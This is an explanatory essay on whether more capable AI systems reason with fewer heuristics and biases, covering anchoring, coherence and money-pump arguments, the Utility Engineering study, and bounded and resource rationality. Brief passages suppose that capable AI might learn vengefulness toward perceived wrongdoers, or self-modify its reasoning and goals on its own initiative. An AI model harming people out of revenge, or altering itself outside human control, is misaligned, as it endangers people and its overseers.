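# Whether more capable AI reasons with fewer heuristics and biases

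## What heuristics and biases are, in people and in machines

People make many of their judgements with heuristics, which are rules or shortcuts that ignore some information or skip some computation to reach an answer with less effort. Heuristics mostly work well, but they also lead to what psychologists call cognitive biases, in which judgements or choices repeatedly depart in the same direction from a stated norm, such as logic, probability theory or consistency. More recently, researchers have found some of the same errors in language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is an open question whether these systems use fewer shortcuts and make fewer of these errors as they become more capable.

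An irrelevant number can shift people's estimates, an effect Tversky and Kahneman (1974) call anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, they describe an experiment in which subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that got 10 and 45 per cent in the group that got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

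Anchoring also occurs when the starting number comes from a person's own unfinished calculation. In another of their experiments, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. A student who multiplies the first three numbers reaches 336 in the descending sequence and 6 in the ascending one, then adjusts upwards too little. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

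The two errors look alike but need different remedies. More computation eliminates the multiplication error, because a student with a pencil and a minute to spare gets 40,320 whichever way the sequence runs. Arithmetic can't produce the number of African countries in the UN, so to avoid the wheel error a person must either know the figure or recognize that the wheel carries no information about it and ignore the wheel's number.

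Language models anchor too. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) could measure directly how far an anchor moves those probabilities. It included alternative questions and anchors, because a model may have memorised the famous ones. Across six open-source models, the probabilities mostly shifted towards the anchor, though the size of the shift varied a lot between models.

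A more capable reasoner free of the shift would, at a minimum, give the same answer whatever number the wheel produced. This consistency is different from accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. A test that only counts correct answers could therefore miss the bias or suggest progress against it that never happened.

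Freedom from the shift also asks for more than avoiding the human mistake, since a model might overcorrect and move away from the anchor. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, handles this with a signed score. A model answers two versions of a decision problem, one with the irrelevant feature and one without, by choosing from *n* ordered options. The score is

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

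where μ_T and μ_C are the average options chosen with and without the feature, and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. If a high anchor moves the average choice from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-point scale, s is 0.2. A model at −0.2 has not escaped the influence of the anchor either. Only a score of zero means that the answer does not depend on it.

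All of this assumes that the feature is irrelevant. A number spun on a wheel of fortune clearly is. But in ordinary conversation, a number that someone mentions just before asking a question is often a clue, and a reasoner that ignored every such number would do worse.

### Shortcuts, and fast and slow thinking

The word "heuristic" came to suggest error only in the 1970s, according to Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) in *Homo Heuristicus*. The mathematician George Polya considered heuristics indispensable for finding a proof, and Herbert Simon and early AI researchers used them to make computers smart. With the work of Tversky and Kahneman, heuristics became mainly an explanation of why people are not smart. Yet Tversky and Kahneman themselves called heuristics quite useful in general. In their opening example, people judge distance partly by how sharply they see an object, a sensible rule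 that leads them to overestimate distances in poor visibility. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, insist that one has to test whether a given shortcut reduces accuracy.

To account for these errors, dual-process theory distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking ("System 1") from slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni, 2026) summarises Kahneman's version, in which fast thinking is a primary source of many cognitive biases and slow thinking can override it. The names do not refer to two actual systems in the brain. According to *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias*, they caught on because they make the idea easier to follow.

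The theory fits some of the older evidence. Tversky and Kahneman found that people with extensive statistical training avoid elementary errors such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a run of red in roulette. But they also found that these people still make similar errors in more intricate problems when they think intuitively. If the analogy between people and machines holds, the theory predicts that a system's bias should shrink as it deliberates for longer.

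### Three meanings of "bias"

A cognitive bias exists only relative to a norm. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, subjects read short personality sketches and judged how likely it was that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some subjects believed that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others believed that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, the odds on "engineer" should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first condition. Subjects gave essentially the same answers in both. The norm here is probability theory, and anyone who claims to have found a bias similarly needs to say what the unbiased answer would have been.

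Machine-learning researchers use "bias" for something every learner needs in order to generalise beyond its data. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. Gordon and Desjardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for such a choice "other than strict consistency with the instances". Suppose the data are 2, 4, 8. The next number is 16 if the rule is doubling and 14 if the rule is n² − n + 2, and the data fit both rules. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) stresses that every learning method, including deep neural networks, must have restrictive inductive biases. The key idea in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) is a "soft" inductive bias, which is a preference rather than a hard limit. A large network could represent a great many solutions, and training favours some of them.

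Statisticians mean a third thing. Let an estimator answer the same question many times. Its bias is the gap between its average answer and the truth, which is the part of the error that repeats across attempts. Its variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average, the part that changes from attempt to attempt. The average squared error is then

error = bias² + variance

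with a further term for noise if the target itself fluctuates. Say the truth is 100. Estimator A answers 80 half the time and 120 the other half. Its average is exactly right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 400 and so is its error. Estimator B answers 105 or 115. Its average is 110, which gives a squared bias of 100, and its variance is 25, for an error of 125. The biased estimator is much the better one.

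Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with curves. They took a temperature pattern that follows a cubic curve, drew samples of 30 noisy observations from it, and fitted polynomials of different degrees. A quadratic cannot match a cubic, so its predictions are biased, while a polynomial of degree 10 can match it and has no such bias. The quadratic still predicted better on average, because the more flexible curve also fitted the noise in each sample. The preference for simple curves is an inductive bias that produces a statistical bias, and no cognitive bias is involved.

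Confusing these meanings can reverse a conclusion, because the same cognitive bias can appear as either statistical bias or variance. Suppose the two median answers from the UN experiment, 25 and 45, were the only answers anyone gave. If the questioner always shows people the number 65, the answer is always 45, and the anchor's whole effect goes into the bias term. If the wheel is equally likely to land on 10 or 65 each time, the answers vary between 25 and 45, and the anchor's effect appears as a variance of 100.

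In public debate, "bias" often means unfair treatment of social groups. Jacomuzzi and colleagues warn against treating this as interchangeable with cognitive bias, although the two can interact.

### How language models come about, and what studies mean by "capable"

Developers build a language model in stages, beginning with pretraining. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, mostly written by people. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. This trains the model to predict what people write, whether or not it is correct, so it learns from a forum post that commits the gambler's fallacy just as it does from a textbook page that explains the fallacy.

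In post-training, developers turn the model into the assistant that users meet by training it further on instructions with good responses, on ratings from people or other AI systems, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can check the answer. This stage can reduce or increase a model's biases, and Kraishan reviews earlier findings of both effects. Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive errors seen in older GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, whereas Itzhak and colleagues found that training on instructions can introduce biases the model lacked before.

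A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so longer reasoning applies more computation to the question without changing the model's parameters. This has improved performance in mathematics, coding and other fields with checkable answers. People often liken it to slow thinking, but researchers can measure how much of it a model does, which psychologists have never been able to do with human deliberation.

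Capability is how well a system performs across tasks, and no study measures all of it. Some studies use model size, the number of parameters, but larger models have often also had more training data. Others use benchmark scores, which are weighted towards the skills the benchmark tests. Release date is easy to find, but a newer model usually differs from an older one in size, data and post-training. Reasoning length looks like the cleanest proxy, but the length a researcher requests can differ from the length the model uses. Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 437, 575 and 620 on average, and GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 at every limit. Plotting results against these limits would suggest an eightfold increase in reasoning, far more than the actual increase in either model.

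### Where an AI's bias could come from

Suppose a language model's estimate drifts towards an arbitrary number in the prompt. This could happen for at least three reasons, and what we should expect from the next, more capable model depends on the reason.

The model may have done too little computation, like the students who had five seconds for a long multiplication. If so, larger models and longer reasoning should both reduce the error, and it should return when problems get harder or the model has less room to reason. This is the explanation under which dual-process theory applies to machines.

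The drift may come from the training data. People's written estimates follow anchors, and a model that predicts human text well will reproduce the pattern. A better predictor might reproduce it more faithfully, or it might equally have learned more from the many pages that explain anchoring and warn against it. Training on human text therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the error will grow or shrink as models improve. It does suggest that the error will depend on the data, and that longer reasoning helps only if the model applies the relevant warnings.

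Or training may have rewarded the drift toward the user's number. If raters prefer answers that take that number seriously, post-training will strengthen the tendency, and a system that is better at earning high ratings will show more of it. Training on tasks with checkable answers discourages anchoring where it leads to wrong answers. If this is the cause, added capability could make the bias larger or smaller, depending on what the reward favours.

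These sources can act together, so a single score on an anchoring test cannot separate them, but comparisons can help. Varying the length of reasoning in one model tests whether too little computation is a source, and comparing a model before and after post-training shows what post-training added. A trend across release dates combines the effects of all three.

Revenge is commonly explained as a shortcut that evolved for deterrence, in which people retaliate out of anger without working out each time whether retaliation is worthwhile. If AI systems stop using human shortcuts as they become more capable, they might drop this one too and harm a wrongdoer only when they expect the harm to change future behaviour (instrumental punishment). If they instead learn human shortcuts from human writing, they might also learn vengefulness, the wish to harm a perceived wrongdoer for its own sake.

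There are three main views of how greater capability affects heuristics and biases. The first is that it removes them, because a system has to stop making systematic mistakes to get better at its tasks. The second is that every finite reasoner needs heuristics, so even a very capable AI would have to choose shortcuts that make the best use of limited time and computation. The third is that trained models inherit biases from their data, so the errors of a capable AI depend on the data it learned from, most of which was written by people.

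## The view that greater capability removes biases

The best-known case for this view is *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that certain tendencies, which he called drives, will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive towards rational economic behaviour. A system with goals has a reason to improve itself, including by reducing its own irrationality, because a better system achieves more of its goals.

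The incentive to repair flawed reasoning is strong because the repair lasts. Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper. A bad move may lose the robot one game, but fixing the flaw in its reasoning that led to the move improves its play in every later game.

People and animals are under some pressure to be rational too. Traders take money from people who make predictable mistakes, and competing species exploit each other's mistakes. But this pressure only acts on mistakes that a competitor is currently exploiting. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to examine its own structure for every possible vulnerability and to have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". A bias would therefore stay if removing it took more resources than the bias wastes.

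Omohundro recognised that self-modification also carries a risk. A change that subtly alters a system's goals could make it act against its present goals for the rest of its existence, so he expects such systems to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves. Salib (2026) goes much further in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that the familiar reasons for people to fear a more capable AI also apply to an AI considering whether to create a more capable version of itself. This seems a stronger argument against building a successor than against fixing a single flaw, but a system that couldn't tell what else a repair would change might well leave the flaw alone.

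### Minds without human flaws

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compares two kinds of digital mind. An upload, a hypothetical software copy of a human mind, would have to modify itself to overcome its human biases. An artificial general intelligence might lack those biases from the start if designers built it on computer-science principles, with little or no resemblance to the human psyche.

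Sotala traces some human biases to limited computation and to assumptions that no longer fit the environment. People asked how much a company will grow in the next five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. Considering why the growth might stop takes deliberate thought. A digital mind could edit the heuristic so that it never accepted the easy answer without a further check. Other biases may come from human social life. For instance, people may have evolved to be overconfident about their own success because confidence persuades others to ally with them. An AI without that history would not have acquired the bias in that way.

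Much of this depends on how easily a mind can understand and modify itself, as Sotala says. If intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving it might be slow and difficult. Today's language models don't much resemble the designed mind he imagined. Developers train them on human text instead of writing their rules of reasoning by hand, so a programmer can't remove anchoring by deleting a line of code. For these systems, the view has to rest mainly on biases disappearing, and much less on their being absent from the start.

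### Money pumps

The usual argument that a capable system would care about being consistent is that inconsistency makes it worse off by its own standards. Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose this agent starts in Chicago with $100 and will pay $1 to move to a city it prefers. It pays $1 to go to New York, $1 to go on to Memphis and $1 to return to Chicago, where it now has $97. In this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, the agent agrees to every trade and has $1 left after 33 laps.

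The agent can stop the losses by reversing any one of its circular preferences. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with pizza toppings. Three toppings can be ranked from best to worst in six ways, and an agent that follows any one of these rankings won't pay to trade in circles. The argument therefore requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent, whatever they are.

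An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money as well. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

Anchoring is open to the same kind of exploitation when someone else controls the anchor. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the median estimate of the percentage of African countries in the UN was 25 after people saw the number 10 and 45 after they saw 65. An agent with the same bias might trade a contract that pays $1 per percentage point, always at its current estimate. A trader could show the agent 65, sell it the contract for $45, then show it 10 and buy the contract back for $25, making $20 without knowing the true figure.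 If the anchor never changed, the agent could be consistent and its estimate would still be anchored, but only someone who knew more about the true figure could profit from it.

### What the coherence theorems assume

Defenders of the view often make the larger claim that an agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it maximises expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility gives every outcome a number, its utility, and weights it by the outcome's probability. A lottery with a 50 per cent chance of utility 10 and a 50 per cent chance of utility 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent chooses it over a certain utility of 4.

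Writers on AI safety have often attributed this claim to "coherence theorems". The most famous of the theorems they cite is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It holds that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit the pattern of expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
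- **Transitivity:** if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

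This theorem does not involve exploitation or loss. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that the other theorems people cite have the same gap. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. According to Thornley, no theorem shows that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

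His main target is completeness. An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what he calls a preferential gap. Slightly improving one option shows which. If the agent is indifferent between two pots of $10, it will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

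An agent with a preferential gap can avoid being money-pumped. Say it has the egg and a dollar, and has no preference between these and the album, or between the album and the egg alone. It could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg, and end up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't require it to make both swaps. Thornley's agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, so after giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses to swap the album for the egg alone.

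Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent against every money pump for completeness. The rule also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will face, and can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

### Replies to Thornley

Some of the disagreement is about words. One commenter on Thornley's post offered a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch between possible worlds. If no sequence of switches can drain the agent's money, its preferences are not circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that ruling out circular preferences is far from proving that the agent maximises expected utility. The commenter also acknowledged that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences, so the theorem assumes the condition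 in dispute.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructed a money pump that would force an agent with preferential gaps into a loss. In a footnote to *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley objects to the argument's assumption that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still available. The argument would apply to advanced AI systems only if they also chose this way, and an agent that remembers the options it turned down does not.

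Researchers disagree about whether preferential gaps would last. *Why Not Subagents?*, in which John Wentworth revisits his earlier defence of incomplete preferences, treats an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have complete preferences. Suppose the committee has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. The member who prefers the egg vetoes the first swap, so the committee misses out on a dollar that every member would have liked. The members could do better with a contract covering both trades, and *Why Not Subagents?* argues that such contracts will tend to make the committee's preferences complete. Thornley replied in the discussion of the paper that the loss comes from one short-sighted veto rule, and that an agent with gaps can use a different rule.

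Nuño Sempere pointed out in the comments on Thornley's post that a highly intelligent system might find that complete preferences over all possible trades take too much computation, and accept a good deal of incompleteness. Omohundro's own argument includes a condition about the resources that consistency requires, and this condition could leave a lot of inconsistency in place.

The view doesn't depend on a theorem. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended the weaker claim that coherence arguments describe a force on AI systems. A speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* likewise expects sufficiently capable systems not to pass up valuable things they could get for free. That expectation is plausible for circular preferences and Dutch books, which make an agent lose something for no benefit. Thornley's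 objection doesn't refute that part of the case.

The prediction that greater capability removes biases is weaker for framing effects, in which people's choices change with the description of the same options. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, point out that the norm against these effects presupposes complete preferences. Someone with no settled preference between two treatments might choose based on how they are described, and this need not be a mistake. A very capable AI with incomplete preferences could do the same.

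### Do more capable models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering*. They showed language models pairs of outcomes, each described in a short text, and asked which one the model preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted a statistical model to the answers:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

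Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If x has an average utility 1 point higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The proxy for capability was a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Models with higher scores had more decisive preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Circular preferences also became rarer, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Omohundro's argument would lead one to expect this trend, although these models had been trained by their developers and had not repaired themselves.

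The method can make order bias look like indifference. If a model always picks the first option, its answers will split evenly once the researchers swap the order, even though an irrelevant feature determined every answer. An even split could also reflect a preferential gap, and researchers need a further comparison with a slightly improved option to distinguish this from indifference. Consistent answers to a questionnaire also don't guarantee that a model will act on the preferences it states. And a model could rank hundreds of outcomes without any circular preferences while an anchor in the prompt still skewed its numerical estimates.

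### Are more intelligent people less biased?

Sotala cites a 1998 study by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West as finding that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to some major biases. These include overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had seen it coming. He takes this as evidence that limited computation causes at least some of the flaws in human reasoning.

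The same two psychologists later found many biases for which this doesn't hold. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and West gave university students a series of classic problems and measured their ability by their scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. In many of the problems, each student saw only one version, such as one with a high anchor or one with a low anchor. The researchers then checked whether answers to the two versions differed less among students with higher scores.

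Across seven studies, ability was largely unrelated to anchoring, framing effects, neglect of base rates (as in the engineers and lawyers problem) and myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of one's own side. But in a further experiment, students with higher scores were better at avoiding other errors, including belief bias, in which people accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, and probability matching, in which people guess each outcome as often as it occurs. If a light is red 70 per cent of the time and green otherwise, guessing red 70 per cent of the time will be right in 58 per cent of cases, while always guessing red will be right in 70 per cent.

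University students vary less in ability than the general population, which tends to weaken correlations. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ability did predict performance on the other tasks. Stanovich and West suggest that to avoid a bias, people must know the relevant rule, recognize that the problem calls for it, and have enough mental capacity to override the intuitive answer. Intelligence helps most with the override. A student told to judge only whether an argument is valid knows what to guard against, but one who sees a single anchor gets no hint that anything needs correcting.

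The analogy with AI is loose because models differ from one another far more than university students do, and a large language model has probably been trained on more text about anchoring than any student in these studies has read. But knowing about a bias is different from recognising when it affects a judgement, and the human results suggest that greater ability may do little to improve that recognition.

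### What the view predicts

The strong form of this view implies that as models become more capable, their bias scores will approach zero and stay there, without passing into the opposite bias. This should be as true of anchoring as of logical errors. Longer reasoning should help with errors caused by too little computation. If revenge is only an evolutionary leftover, a very capable AI should also punish only when it expects some benefit, though Omohundro notes a case in which an agent gains by adopting a desire to retaliate even when retaliating harms it, and letting others see that desire.

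A weaker form of the view, that training removes the errors its tasks penalise, seems more plausible for current models. Markets and evolution act similarly on mistakes that competitors exploit. On this view, errors in mathematics or programming should disappear sooner than a bias that shifts a one-off estimate no one checks. Even this version would be less plausible if highly capable models kept a bias that had repeatedly lowered their reward in training.

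Omohundro's self-improving AI could correct biases that these pressures leave in place, but it would have to find them first. An estimate of 45 that came from the wheel looks the same as one that came from knowledge. Software has an advantage over people here, since Sotala suggests that a digital mind could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself to test modifications. It could show different copies different anchors, and the gap between their answers would reveal the bias. But it would have to think of this test, and the comparison would miss any error that all the copies make in the same way. If it then used its own judgement to decide which copies reason best, a bias in that judgement could determine which ones it kept.

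## The view that every finite reasoner needs heuristics

Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to repair a flaw in its reasoning only if the repair was worth the resources it took. People who think that every finite reasoner needs heuristics also start from limited resources. For many problems, finding the exact answer takes more time and computation than any mind or machine will ever have. On this view, a more capable AI would have better heuristics but would still need them.

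The economist Herbert Simon made the classic case for this view in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory at the time assumed that people know their options, can rank every outcome and can calculate which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs these calculations when a choice is at all complicated. He wanted to replace this "global rationality" with one that fits the information and computing power people actually have. This is usually called bounded rationality, a term that first appeared in 1957, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper.

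One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who receives offers one at a time. The best policy is to accept an offer only if it beats what the seller can expect from waiting. If tomorrow is the last day and offers are spread evenly between $10,000 and $20,000, the seller should accept anything above $15,000 today. With more days ahead, the calculation requires the probability of every possible offer on every later day, which real sellers don't know. Simon's seller starts with a high acceptance price, watches the offers and adjusts the price until an offer meets it. This is satisficing, which means searching only until something is good enough.

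Simon treated how to act well within one's limits and how to raise those limits as separate questions. A faster computer raises the limits, but its user still has to decide what to leave out.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

Chess shows how little a faster computer can help. Simon estimated that eight more moves by each player from the middle of a game allow about 10^24 legal continuations, which implies about 32 legal moves per turn. At that rate, 40 moves by each player allow about 10^120. A computer that checks every continuation would have to become 1,000 times faster to look one more move ahead for each side. Many continuations lead to the same position, so a computer could save work by checking each position only once, but *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of positions at about 10^47. Checking them all at a billion billion per second would take about 3 × 10^21 years.

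Chess players choose moves after examining only a small fraction of the possible continuations. Simon described a procedure in which a player picks a promising move, looks for a reply that would refute it, and tries another move if there is one. When he tested it on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each. The procedure can miss the best move because it stops once it finds a good one.

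Reasoning about uncertain evidence is difficult for the same reason. A Bayesian network represents uncertain facts, such as a patient's diseases and symptoms, with a table of each fact's probability given its direct causes. The obvious way to find the probability of flu given a fever and a cough is to add up the probabilities of all combinations of the other facts, but 100 yes-or-no facts have about 10^30 combinations. Some methods use the network's structure and are often much faster. But Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that computing these probabilities exactly is NP-hard.

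NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a solution might take very long. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for any NP-hard problem.

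Cooper's proof relies on satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. This is one of the hardest problems in NP. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that a Bayesian network can encode any such problem. For instance, the network can treat each variable as a fair coin toss and include one more variable that is true exactly when the formula is true. The probability that this added variable is true is above zero only if some assignment works, so anyone who could always compute that probability quickly could also solve satisfiability quickly.

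Huggins describes a later proof by Dagum and Luby that even approximating the probabilities to within a guaranteed margin is NP-hard. But they also found a fast randomized method that works as long as a fact's causes don't change its probability by too large a factor. The hardness results are about the worst cases, which an AI may rarely meet.

They also don't show that a finite reasoner's errors must lean in one direction. A method that guesses too high as often as too low is inexact, but it isn't biased in the way that anchoring is. Deriving anchoring from limited computation therefore requires a further argument.

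### How a biased answer can be the best use of time

One argument for this view comes from *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), which treats human thinking as the optimal use of limited computational resources. The idea also applies to machines. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions for robotics and control* (2021) argues that maximising expected utility is an unrealistic ideal for any intelligent system with finite computation, because it ignores the computation needed to find the best action.

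*Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) states the alternative as a formula. In simplified form, the resource rationality of a heuristic h is

RR(h) = E[u(result)] − E[cost]

where E stands for the expected value, u(result) is the utility of the result the heuristic produces, and the cost is whatever else the reasoner could have done with the time and computation. The best heuristic is the one with the highest score among those that a particular brain can carry out in a particular environment. A machine has different hardware and different costs, so its best heuristic for the same problem may not be the human one.

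In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) used this approach to explain anchoring. In their model, the mind starts from the anchor and repeatedly considers a small change to its estimate. *Pause before action* explains that the mind is more likely to accept a change if the new value is more probable or the current one less so. In the simplest version, the mind always accepts a move to a more probable value, and if the new value is half as probable as the current one, it accepts the move half the time. After enough steps, the estimates no longer depend on the starting point. But the mind can make reasonably accurate decisions long before then, so it may do best to stop while its estimates still lean towards the anchor.

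A simple example shows why. Suppose an estimate starts out 100 units too high and each step of thinking removes a fifth of the remaining error. After n steps the error is 100 × 0.8^n. If each step costs as much as 2 units of error, the reasoner should choose the n that minimises

100 × 0.8^n + 2n

The 11th step reduces the error from about 10.7 to about 8.6, which is just enough to justify taking it. The 12th would reduce the error to about 6.9, which is not enough. So the reasoner should stop after 11 steps, with an answer that is still about 8.6 units too high.

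Now suppose that the cost of each step of computation falls tenfold, to 0.2. The reasoner should take 21 steps, which leaves an error of only about 0.9. But on a harder problem, where each step removes only 2 per cent of the error, the error after n steps is 100 × 0.98^n. At the lower cost, the reasoner should stop after 114 steps, when the error is about 10. That is about ten times as many steps as it took on the original problem at the original cost, and its answer is slightly more biased.

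More generally, if each step costs c and leaves a fraction r of the error, the error remaining at the best stopping point is at most c / (1 − r) and usually close to it. This limit is 10 in the original example, 1 with cheaper computation, and 10 again on the harder problem. Bias therefore falls only if computation gets cheaper faster than problems get harder. People tend to give more capable systems harder work, so an AI could look less biased over time on a fixed test while remaining just as biased on its actual tasks.

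The example assumes that every step helps, which is true of the students' multiplication but not of the wheel-of-fortune question. It also takes the starting point as given, so the model explains why people adjust too little from an anchor better than why they would use a random number as one.

If the account is right, people should adjust further when they can easily spare the time or when mistakes have serious consequences. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that people adapt how many adjustments they make and come close to the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. The wheel-of-fortune experiment fits less well, since paying the subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Perhaps the subjects knew so little that more thinking would not have improved their estimates.

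Another difficulty is that a reasoner can't find the best stopping point without knowing how much time or effort more thinking would take and how much it would help. Simon noted that someone who could measure both could calculate how persistently to search, but he argued that people generally can't. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) object that such calculations bring back the heavy computation that heuristics were supposed to avoid, and they prefer simple stopping rules. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) suggests that the task can be reduced to choosing from a learned set of computations. A reasoner that has learned which computations usually help doesn't have to work out the best stopping point each time, though what it has learned may be wrong for an unfamiliar problem.

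### When ignoring information improves accuracy

In resource-rational analysis, heuristics save effort but lose some accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that heuristics often lose no accuracy. When data are scarce or noisy, a simple rule can predict better than a flexible method because the flexible method also fits the noise in its data, as with the temperature curves. This can happen even if gathering information and computing take no effort. They call this a less-is-more effect.

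Their main example is a heuristic called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person goes through a list of cues, such as whether each city has a major-league soccer team, starting with the cue that has most often pointed to the right answer. The person stops at the first cue on which the cities differ and picks the city that cue points to, ignoring the remaining cues and how the cues are related to each other.

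Todd and Gigerenzer report how take-the-best and three other methods performed on 20 data sets. Multiple regression weights each cue and adds up the results, while Dawes's rule counts the cues for and against each option. The minimalist heuristic works like take-the-best but tries the cues in random order.

| Method | Correct on new data | Correct on known data | Cues used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
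| Take-the-best | 71% | 75% | 2.4 |
| Dawes's rule | 69% | 73% | 7.7 |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 77% | 7.7 |
| Minimalist | 65% | 69% | 2.2 |

Regression did best on the data used to set its weights, but on new data it did worse than take-the-best, which used less than a third as many cues. The minimalist heuristic used the fewest cues and did worst, so using few cues did not guarantee accuracy.

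Gigerenzer and Brighton also describe a study that compared 14 optimising investment methods with the rule of dividing money equally among all available funds. The optimising methods had ten years of stock data to learn from, which equal division did not need. Equal division ranked first of the 15 methods on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another. None of the optimising methods consistently earned better returns than this rule.

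On the city problem, whether this advantage fades as data grow depends on how the methods are tested. Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and several other flexible methods. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when the methods learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, but the flexible methods did better with more data. Brighton replied that the test had included the cities the methods had learned from, which favours methods that fit those cities too closely. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size.

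This reply saves the example but doesn't answer the general objection. Gigerenzer and Brighton say that the better method can depend on the amount of data, and a more elaborate version of take-the-best outperformed the original in one of their simulated environments. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, so they should need such simple rules less on questions that the text covers well. The rules could still help where there are few relevant examples, such as in predicting which of two new companies will survive.

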